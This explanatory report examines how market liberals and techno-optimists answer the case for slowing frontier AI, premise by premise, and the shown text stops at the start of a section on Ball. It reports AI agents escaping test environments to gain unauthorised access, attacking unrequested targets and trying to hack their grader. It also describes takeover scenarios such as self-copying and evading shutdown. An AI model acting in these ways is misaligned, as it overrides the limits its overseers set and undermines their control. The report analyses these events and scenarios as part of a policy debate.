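# How market-liberal and techno-optimist thinkers respond to existential risk arguments

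## The argument for caution and the commitments it challenges

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers, philosophers and company heads believe that advanced AI poses one. They worry most about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task, and about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to hold and act on the values its makers intend. Many of them argue that, because of this risk, companies or governments should slow, license, pause or ban the development of the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. This report calls that argument the case for caution.

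Two overlapping groups of writers have found this argument hard to accept. Market liberals favour private property, open competition and limited government. Techno-optimists believe that technology has greatly benefited people and expect it to keep doing so. Both groups have long faced opponents who wanted to restrain new industries in the name of public safety, and many of their members see the warnings about AI as another example. Others accept part of the argument. Breaking it into separate claims helps show where they all disagree with it.

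### The six premises

Advocates of caution differ among themselves, but most versions of the argument need these six claims.

1. *People are likely to build AI far more capable than they are.* Companies already use AI to help build the next AI, and each improvement makes the helper better. Chess programs have long beaten their own programmers, and the claim is that something similar will happen in science, business and war.

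2. *Such an AI could gain decisive power.* It would not need magic. A dictator takes over a country with persuasion, money and loyal helpers, and a system that could run on millions of machines, earn money and talk to everyone at once might acquire all of those.

3. *It may not share human aims.* Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding results, and what a system learns to pursue can differ from what the developer wanted. A system that gets its reward for high test marks may learn to tamper with the marking.

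4. *The first serious failure may be irreversible.* When a medicine turns out to be harmful, the maker withdraws it and doctors learn something. Nobody can withdraw a system that has copied itself onto computers around the world and can outwit whoever tries to switch it off.

5. *Firms and states in competition will not correct this unaided.* A company that holds back a model for six months bears the cost in lost customers, while most of the safety benefit goes to strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality, and two rival governments face the same bad incentive.

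6. *Deliberate restraint would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.* Closing a bridge for inspection makes thousands of people late, and it is worth doing if the inspectors can find the crack. With AI, the extra time has to buy real safety, and the delay must not cost more than it saves, in late cures for instance, or in ground lost to a less careful rival.

Premises 1 to 5 describe a danger and premise 6 recommends a remedy, so a person can believe in the danger and still oppose every proposed restraint. The case for the danger also requires all five premises to be true. If someone gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. A critic can therefore greatly weaken the argument without refuting any single premise.

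But a 3 per cent chance of extinction is still frightening, and many people in the field give higher estimates. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith (2026) cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, and the average was between 15 and 20 per cent. These are opinions and may be wrong. Still, a critic who argues the risk down to a few per cent has to say how much restraint that would justify.

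The list only partly covers catastrophic misuse. Misuse does not depend on premise 3, because a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with a perfectly obedient AI. Several of the writers who dismiss AI takeover take misuse seriously.

### Who is replying

Classical liberals want a limited state that enforces rights and contracts and may do some things that markets do badly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is a good representative of this view. In the essay *2023*, Ball (2026) says people must keep pluralism, open debate, minority rights, private property and individual liberty through whatever changes AI brings. Elsewhere Ball has called the state "a kind of tragic necessity", a phrase that Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* quotes at the centre of its discussion.

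Libertarians are stricter, holding that the state may protect people and their property from force and fraud but should do little else. The policy analyst Adam Thierer gave them a working rule for technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Under this rule, people may try new technology by default, and society deals with harms as they appear. The opposite rule is the precautionary principle, under which an activity that might do grave harm should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough.

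Techno-optimism is a view about history more than about government. Ball, who also holds it, describes it as the belief that technology's net effect on people has been "overwhelmingly good". Its best-known statement is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Fortune (2023) highlighted its claims that free markets lift people from poverty and that centralised systems need not look out for the individual. Andreessen mentioned regulation only when he listed techno-optimism's enemies, which include "regulatory capture", the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A second Fortune article (2023) described the hoped-for result, a world in which AI and energy cost so little that "all physical goods become as cheap as pencils".

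Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", co-founded it. Its members call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", and some of them hope to spread consciousness through the universe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen's manifesto a month later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin agrees that most technologies leave people better off and that handing control to governments often ends disastrously, but he thinks AI is unusually likely to be an exception. He proposes d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

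These labels overlap a great deal. In one passage of his manifesto, Andreessen combines free-market economics with an explicit endorsement of accelerationism. The Genetic Literacy Project reprinted that passage alongside a critic's complaint that the manifesto is a catechism without evidence. The Free Market Futurist, a newsletter by a pro-market writer, welcomed the manifesto and offered to match every section of it with an article from its archive.

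A person can also hold some of these commitments without holding others. Ball, who says he opposes almost all AI regulation, co-wrote a newspaper article with Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, in favour of "appropriate guardrails" against catastrophic risk. According to Compact, many of Ball's former e/acc allies then denounced him as a turncoat. A libertarian could think most new technology worthless and still deny that the state may forbid it. Someone who wants maximum growth might welcome a government that overrode local objections to new power stations.

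People on both sides of the debate also have high hopes for AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

### Three commitments and the premises they put in doubt

Most of these writers share a commitment to competition, to industrialisation and to scientific progress, in varying strengths.

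People value competition partly for its results and partly because they fear the alternative, a monopoly that citizens can't leave when it serves them badly. The economist Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, so no central office can collect it. Ball's example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, where no single employee knows how to do everything the firm does.

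Someone who thinks this way will doubt premise 5 first. Ball argues that alignment is more like a car's powertrain than its airbags. Nobody will let an AI represent them to other people unless they trust its judgement, so there should be market demand for better alignment. He concedes that no one knows how well current methods will work on much more capable systems. People who believe in competition also have reason to doubt premise 2, since rival AIs would obstruct each other. They doubt premise 6 because whoever enforces restraint gains power over everyone else.

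Compact points out a problem here for market liberals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and has asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to create one. If it could, leaving the industry alone might produce the concentration of power that classical liberals have always warned against. Ball replied that he does not think a singleton likely. His answer is consistent, but it relies heavily on denying premise 2. A market liberal who came to believe premise 2 could not fall back on a general preference for free enterprise, because free enterprise would then lead to the singleton.

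The commitment to industrialisation comes from the last two and a half centuries, in which machines and cheap energy made ordinary people far richer than their ancestors. Ball, in his reply to Compact, called the Industrial Revolution the best precedent for AI. He wrote that much of it was done "to people rather than by them" and that it ended up for the better, though a reasonable person at the time would not have been crazy to oppose it. Anyone who reads history this way will suspect that restraint does more harm than it seems to at the time (premise 6), since those who lose most from a delay are often people not yet born. Factories, laboratories and power lines also take time to build, even if a machine can design them quickly, which makes a sudden seizure of power (premise 2) less likely. And people eventually addressed many industrial harms, which makes premise 4 look too pessimistic.

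Scientific progress has the most personal appeal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Every year of delay in medicine has similar victims, so this commitment too makes people wary of premise 6. It also favours trial and error. Ball argues that better models of the world come from experiments, which no amount of intelligence lets anyone skip. He therefore expects people to "muddle through" alignment with steady small improvements, and rejects premise 4, that they must get it right on the first try.

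However, faith in science makes premise 1 harder to deny, so it is odd for a techno-optimist to answer the case for caution by predicting that AI will stall. Ball sees no law of nature that caps intelligence at the human level, and he strongly suspects that people will build machines smarter than themselves within a decade.

### What made the dispute urgent in 2026

Specialists had argued about existential risk for years, mostly with each other. In 2026 the argument reached the general public, in large part because of people inside the companies.

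On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter to the US government, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. These claims amount to premises 1 and 5, and they come from people who work for the competing companies. The letter asks for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it,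 but does not ask anyone to start slowing down yet.

The same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years at the two companies, wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Smith points out that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and Daniel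 Kokotajlo from OpenAI in 2024. Coxon's warning differed mostly in the size of its audience. Smith guesses that the reasons include AI's recent solution of a famous mathematics problem and the summer's hacking.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for a change of pace. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The incident is fairly good evidence for premise 3, since the agents plainly pursued something their makers did not want. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the attack hurt nobody and did little economic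 damage, and Amodei's worry that such a swarm could seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months is a forecast.

Amodei also had an answer to the obvious question of what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023, he wrote, studying alignment on the models of the day would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are good experimental subjects, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A believer in trial and error ought to feel the pull of this, because trials teach little if the next one starts before anyone has studied the last. The plan had three steps:

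- outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- coordination on safety standards and speed among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, China above all.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law for companies at or near the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed,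 perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, models that crossed certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei would leave the states free to go further in most areas and keep companies' existing liability for the harm they cause.

Anthropic immediately delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

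Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how long these measures would delay the full automation of AI research. The work was for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. A 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would cause a median delay of about two months. The 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would cause a delay of about two weeks, and the six-week training delay only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The uncertainty is wide, but if these figures are anywhere near right, the voluntary steps gain very little time, though they also burden the public very little, and even the proposed wait falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to use.

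Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. When job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, they tell its rivals why, and the rivals copy the practice. Amodei compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the scheme because Anthropic's safety standards seem far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the head of the leading firm should not set the speed.

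The replies from market liberals and techno-optimists sort fairly well by the premise they deny, though most writers use more than one.

| Kind of reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| AI progress will stall well short of superintelligence | 1: people are likely to build far more capable AI |
| Intelligence does not bring control, because knowledge is scattered, experiments take time and rivals push back | 2: it could gain decisive power |
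| Developers can train AI systems to behave well | 3: it may not share human aims |
| People will find and fix failures as they appear, as they did with earlier technologies | 4: the first serious failure may be irreversible |
| Customers, competitors, courts and insurers will push firms towards safety | 5: competition will not correct this unaided |
| Restraint costs too much in lost growth and late cures, or hands too much power to governments and established firms | 6: restraint lowers the risk at an acceptable cost |
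| Building defences faster protects people better than slowing AI down (d/acc) | 6, in part |

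## The record of past technologies and the burden of proof

Techno-optimists usually begin by arguing that people have predicted disaster from one invention after another and most of those inventions made life better, so predictions of disaster from AI are probably wrong too. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to doubt premise 4 (the first serious failure may be irreversible) and premise 6 (restraint is worth its cost). If new technology nearly always turns out well, it also seems fair to put the burden of proof on the people who want to stop it.

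### The argument from experience

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists problems and the inventions that solved them: the Green Revolution for hunger, electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology causes. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he responded to warnings about AI by arguing that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, and that AI itself had done so before. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, call such episodes "technopanics" and say they flourished in 2023 and early 2024.

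Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that often the same ones did enormous good. So a history of panics can't by itself settle whether the current one is justified. His fuller answer to Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, is that people used to know how to live with both the good and the bad. Fire keeps people warm and wolves away, but people have also used it as a weapon, from burning sticks to atomic bombs. In the Second Industrial Revolution, which Andreessen dates from 1880 to 1940, people took the good and dealt with the bad as it came. Since the 1960s, he says, policymakers have increasingly wanted proof up front that a technology is harmless. He calls that demand a "universal solvent" against new technology, because someone can always think of a possible harm.

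Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example of the harm done by holding back a technology. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American reactors by 2000. By Andreessen's account, regulators then approved no new plant for 40 years, and the country lost its chance of a carbon-free grid. Millions of people in poor countries die each year from breathing wood smoke at home because they lack modern energy. These deaths are easy to overlook, since nobody can point to the power station that would have prevented them. Andreessen reasons the same way about AI and medicine, and the manifesto calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder".

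Thierer gives a reason to expect the good record to continue. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft section of a longer study, he argues that engineers learn mainly by trial and error, building something, seeing it fail in unexpected ways, and then building a better one. A regulator who forbids the trial also prevents the learning. Rules written in advance can cover harms that never occur and miss harms that nobody foresaw. They also become outdated. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated. He prefers remedies that apply after harm occurs, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he expects fewer services, higher prices and slower growth without the freedom to experiment.

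The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 fit this account quite well, since they did little damage and their escape helped persuade Amodei to change course. But the account only works when a failure is small enough that someone can still learn from it, and according to premise 4, the worst failures of a superintelligence would leave no one able to do so.

### Precautionary and proactionary rules

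The precautionary principle has no single official wording. The version Thierer attacks comes from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. A milder one appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 1992. The philosopher Max More sets out both in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), along with the rule he wants to replace them with. He drew up that rule after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group of futurists who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

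| | Wingspread (1998) | Rio (1992) | Proactionary principle (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies restraint | A threat of harm to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects are not scientifically established | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty | An impact with both significant probability and significant severity |
| Who must prove the case | Whoever proposes the activity | The wording does not say | Whoever proposes the restriction |
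| How costs count | No mention | Measures must be cost-effective | Lost opportunities count as fully as direct harms |
| Which risks come first | No ranking | Serious or irreversible ones | Known before hypothetical, immediate before distant, irreversible before passing |

More also mentions an extreme version, under which nobody may develop a technology until science has proved that it will do no harm. Most of the ridicule targets something like this. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026) complains that regulators ask whether anyone can prove there will be no harm, when they should ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Because nobody can prove this, it says, "the machinery stalls". More adds that such a rule would have deprived the world of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

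He is probably right about the extreme version, but few advocates of caution about AI ask for it. Amodei's proposed law, aimed at unacceptable risks, is much closer to the Rio Declaration's version. More thinks every version is skewed against progress, because the people who apply it imagine the worst case for the technology and assume that holding back is harmless. That is a fair complaint about many regulators. A regulator who took the words "cost-effective" seriously would also have to count the harm done by delaying cures.

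Capitalism Magazine also objects that the precautionary principle turns a known mental error into law. Psychologists have found that people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. This bias explains some foolish rules about ordinary products. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a fear of extinction, because extinction would also wipe out every later gain, so even someone who weighed gains and losses equally would want to avoid it.

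More's rule does not clearly favour either side on AI. An opponent of restraint can cite the clause that puts "known and proven" threats ahead of hypothetical ones. An advocate can answer that the rule gives priority to irreversible impacts, and that a 5 per cent chance of extinction is surely significant in probability and severity. More allows decision-makers to discount a harm if people can adapt to it, but extinction would leave nobody to adapt. The rule also requires them to revisit each decision once conditions may have changed, which would suit a temporary pause. More's first draft did not include this requirement.

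Thierer also makes exceptions. He writes that the strictest controls belong where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test, and that governments must also limit nuclear and chemical technology to some degree, even outside the military. In *Existential Risk Emerging Technology Governance* (Technology Liberation Front, 2020), he had already accepted that genuine existential threats need binding law, though he complained that people use the label far too freely.

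How Thierer's test applies to superintelligence depends on how one reads the word "or" in it. If a harm qualifies by being irreversible and catastrophic, then a superintelligence that might take over qualifies, and the leading defender of permissionless innovation ought to favour strict controls on it. If the harm must also be highly probable, then even someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would have to let the developers carry on. Thierer plainly believes that most AI is nothing like a hand grenade. Most advocates of caution agree, and want to restrain only a handful of frontier models.

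The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is too weak to convince anyone. If nobody can tell whether a project carries a 0.5 per cent or a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it goes ahead under More's rule and stops under Wingspread. The choice between them depends mostly on whether one is more afraid of blocking a safe project or allowing a dangerous one. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) note in *Knowing and acting* that the answer varies with a person's interests: people worried about their water do better if everyone waits for more certainty, while others would rather act and fix problems along the way. Extinction would kill everyone, including the investors, so the usual suspicion of other people's motives is a little less useful here.

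### The Industrial Revolution as the hard case

Ball's preferred precedent for AI is the Industrial Revolution, though it is an uncomfortable one for him. In his reply in Compact, he asks what a classical liberal of the time should have thought, and whether they should have "welcomed the rearchitecture of the world", but he leaves the question open.

Output per person in Britain is now more than ten times what it was in 1800, but wages were slow to reflect the early gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages after allowing for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Few weavers would have noticed a rise of about 0.2 per cent a year over their working lives. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by another 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. On these figures, wages in 1900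 were about 2.5 times their 1780 level and output per worker about 2.8 times. Wages had almost caught up, but nearly everyone who had worked through the decades of slow wage growth had died by then.

Allen named the lag "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the Manchester poor in the 1840s. Early death was a worse problem than low wages. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that the average age at death in Manchester's labouring families was 17, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. Infant deaths lower both averages, but the gap is still very large.

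Andreessen writes that technology raises productivity, that productivity raises wages, and that "we have 300 years of history that prove it". Allen's figures support him over the full 120 years but mostly do not over the first 60. The golden ages that techno-optimists choose tend to start after this early period. Andreessen's runs from 1880 to 1940, ending five years before the atomic bomb, and Capitalism Magazine's runs from about 1870 to 1960.

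The record gets worse further back. Ball told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that the agricultural revolution probably damaged human health and wellbeing. The manifesto opens with a remark by the writer Marian Tupy that someone born in Sumer in 4000 BC would have found life in England at the Norman Conquest quite familiar. If farming is about 10,000 years old and the great improvement about 300, the improvement covers roughly 3 per cent of the period. "Technology has always been good for people" is therefore a claim about recent centuries, though this is no reason to expect the improvement to end.

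Ball's liberal in 1800 had none of these figures and could not have known how the century would turn out. He could reasonably have accepted the machines while objecting to much of what their owners did with them, since later generations could still correct the low wages, the smoke and the child labour, and they did correct much of it. This makes the Industrial Revolution a good guide to what AI may do to jobs, and it also shows that the gains can take two generations to arrive. It is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because Ball can say that it turned out for the better only because people survived it.

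### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can know whether AI will be safe, and he does not treat the safety of printing as proof that it will be (Cowen, 2023). The essay first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that March.

He begins by observing that most living Americans have spent their lives in an unusually calm period, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical technology arriving at home. He argues that AI is about to end the technological calm, and that American dominance was already under strain. People are therefore entering a period of historical change with no experience of it, and he suspects that most of their opinions about AI, hopeful or gloomy, are ways of coping.

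Cowen also argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring. It helped cause the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also helped spread the wars of religion and, centuries later, the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying history would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". Since no one could foresee the effects of printing, fire or fossil fuels, he concludes that no one can foresee those of AI, including Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including extinction.

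Cowen argues that clever people talk themselves into expecting doom because destruction is easy to describe. It takes one word, "boom", whereas the millions of adjustments by which a society copes with something new are almost impossible to picture in advance. The longer someone reasons from scratch, the more pessimistic they become. At some point, he says, a person's inner Hayekian has to take over, the part of them that knows how much order arises without planning.

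Last, Cowen responds to the challenge of whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm is ending anyway. In his view, a country that gave up AI would get the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He still favours work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Two months later, on the podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that those worried about AI still had to make a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom over a risk that was far from certain. He has also challenged them to back their forecasts in the financial markets.

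Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the March essay within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, he argues, people would have no idea what was about to happen and would not find that reassuring.

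Alexander then considers better arguments that Cowen might have meant. One is that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. Alexander agrees that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed everyone. But he says that a more intelligent species has also succeeded a less intelligent one in the human family about a dozen times, and wiped it out each time. The first comparison gives a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 per cent. People who argue about AI risk online call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Cowen could also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander replies that anyone can make a danger look small by adding harmless alternatives to the list. A lack of proof does not make the chance zero either. Early in 2020, the new coronavirus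 was passing between people even though many doctors said there was no evidence that it could.

Alexander put the risk at 33 per cent. He reasonably asked what probability Cowen meant by "a distant possibility", since a reader could take the phrase to mean 10 per cent or one in a million, and those would justify very different policies.

Alexander's dozen species are also a flawed comparison. In several cases the older species may have evolved into the newer one, and no older species designed or bought its successor, as people do with AI. His example shows that the hundred inventions are not the only possible comparison, but it does little to show that the successor species are the right one.

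Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* (2023), makes a more damaging reply, partly because he concedes so much. He agrees that nearly every invention of the past 10,000 years was good, as were most of the ones that people suppressed, but he disputes that the fear of AI depends on a detailed story. Early in the Industrial Revolution, someone could have predicted that industrial countries would dominate the rest without knowing anything about railways. A being that watched early humans tame fire could have guessed that other animals would suffer. The prediction about AI, he argues, is equally broad. Machines that are smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves, and have been given goals will by default end up in control, and most of the goals they might have leave no room for people.

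Cowen treats extinction as one narrow possibility among many, whereas Mowshowitz thinks survival on good terms is the narrow one. In the plane analogy, Mowshowitz would refuse to board even with 90 per cent confidence in a safe landing. If everyone really had to fly eventually, he would work on aircraft safety first.

Mowshowitz seems right that people can sometimes foresee the general direction of a change while getting all the details wrong. But the direction he predicts depends on claims that Cowen need not accept, chiefly that the more intelligent party reliably takes control. Cowen's agnosticism is a better objection to elaborate stories of how catastrophe will happen than to that simple claim, which still needs its own argument. Cowen also isn't consistently agnostic, since he predicts in the same essay that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh the bad".

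### Putting numbers on ignorance

Alexander closes with a rule of his own, that anyone completely uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This has the same weakness as the argument he mocks, because the probability depends only on how someone divides up the possible futures. If the options are "people die out" and "people survive", extinction gets one half. Splitting survival into "people stay in charge" and "people live on under AI rule" reduces that to one third, and listing 99 ways of surviving reduces it to 1 per cent.

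It works better to state the risk each comparison implies and how confident one is in that comparison. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent if AI is like earlier inventions and 60 per cent if it is like the arrival of a more capable species. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI is like earlier inventions should then put the risk at 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 60, or about 6 per cent. Someone who has no idea which comparison is right, and gives them equal weight, should put it at about 30 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, a person would have to be more than 98.5 per cent sure that AI is like earlier inventions. That belief may be sensible, but it is a confident belief about AI and can't be justified by ignorance.

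The same calculation is also a problem for advocates of a pause. Starting from the 6 per cent risk, a two-year pause might give researchers time to halve it to 3 per cent, make no difference, or raise it to 9 per cent by handing the lead to careless developers. A person with no idea which of these would happen gives each a one-third chance. The average risk is then still 6 per cent, so the pause sacrifices two years of growth and medicine without improving safety. If the pause instead has a 50 per cent chance of working, a 30 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 20 per cent chance of backfiring, the risk falls to 5.1 per cent. A reduction of nearly one percentage point could matter a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, but an advocate has to defend those odds with evidence, just as Cowen has to defend his.

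Poor forecasting is a problem for anyone who wants to steer technology. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that for more than a decade forecasts had solar power levelling off or shrinking, while it actually grew by about 25 per cent a year. They see this as a reason to expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues on his blog The Technium that in a fast-changing world even standing still has penalties, which may not become visible until much later.

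### Whether AI belongs in the class

A rule can be right almost every time and still be useless. Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* describes a security guard at a shop that burglars visit once every decade or two. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. If he hears ten noises a night and a burglar comes once in 15 years, ignoring them all makes him right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but he does nothing to protect the shop. "Ignore warnings about new technology" could be a rule of this kind. Calling the police at every noise would be no better, and a good guard learns to distinguish a burglar from the wind.

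Critics say that people who worry about AI safety have already raised false alarms. A passage that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten describes the complaint that safety advocates panicked about models trained with 10²³ operations, which turned out to be safe, and then about models trained with 10²⁴, which did too. Anyone who did predict disaster at those sizes should lose some credibility. But if the risk grows with size, the safety of one model is only weak evidence that a larger one will be safe.

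The record also has a gap, because only survivors can examine it. They will see a perfect record of survival whether the risks were large or small. Suppose 1,000 planets each make ten inventions, and every invention has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on its planet. About 350 planets will survive, and the historians on all of them will report that predictions of doom were wrong ten times out of ten.

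Techno-optimists can reasonably answer that an invention with a real chance of killing everyone would presumably have had a larger chance of killing a third of everyone, and survivors would remember that. Accidents with printing, steam and electricity never came close to killing that many people. Opponents of the techno-optimists also cannot dismiss survival as evidence altogether, because they use it themselves. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, a policy chapter on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relies on humanity's survival to argue that natural dangers are small. If asteroids, volcanoes and the like had a 1 in 500 chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be less than 2 per cent.

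That argument needs a long record, and the most dangerous technologies don't have one. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years, so the absence of one is weak evidence against a risk of that size. The Oxford chapter adds that the world has come "extremely close" to one. Andreessen's prime example of excessive caution, the splitting of the atom, is an awkward choice because it was also the first technology that made it possible to destroy most or all of humanity.

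Engineered pathogens belong on the list too. Mowshowitz names bioweapons and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it, among his exceptions to the rule that technology is good. No one has shown that an engineered pathogen ever started a pandemic, though the origin of Covid remains in dispute. But this good record comes from a field with many prohibitions. Governments banned biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s, just as they restrict who can enrich uranium. In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer grants that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. But he thinks most calls for an AI pause are futile because rival countries will not agree.

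Some warnings look foolish later because people acted on them. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm. In 1974 leading biologists called a halt to some experiments that spliced genes between organisms. They agreed on containment rules at Asilomar in California the next year and then went back to work, and nothing terrible happened. Governments later relaxed the rules, so techno-optimists can fairly say that the fears were exaggerated, though advocates of caution can just as fairly call this a pause that went as it should. Most safety work, in factories and elsewhere, came after accidents, as Thierer would expect, but the past that techno-optimists admire still contains a lot of deliberate restraint, so it is poor evidence about what would have happened without any.

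Nuclear bombs, engineered germs and electric lights can't hurt anybody until someone makes or uses them. Mowshowitz sets AI apart mainly because it is "not only a tool" and may come to act on goals of its own. Andreessen rejects this idea in his manifesto, writing that people are and always will be the masters of technology.

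## Whether a superintelligence could or would take over

Andreessen's claim that people will always be the masters of technology could be true if no AI could take control even if it tried, which would make premise 2 (such an AI could gain decisive power) false. Ball has made the most careful case for this. The claim could also be true if no AI would ever try, as Andreessen himself and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue, which is one way to deny premise 3 (it may not share human aims).

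### Ball's argument from the limits of intelligence

Dean Ball assumes, for the sake of argument, that a misaligned superintelligence wants to take over the world and that nobody has built any safeguard to stop it. He contends that it would still fail.

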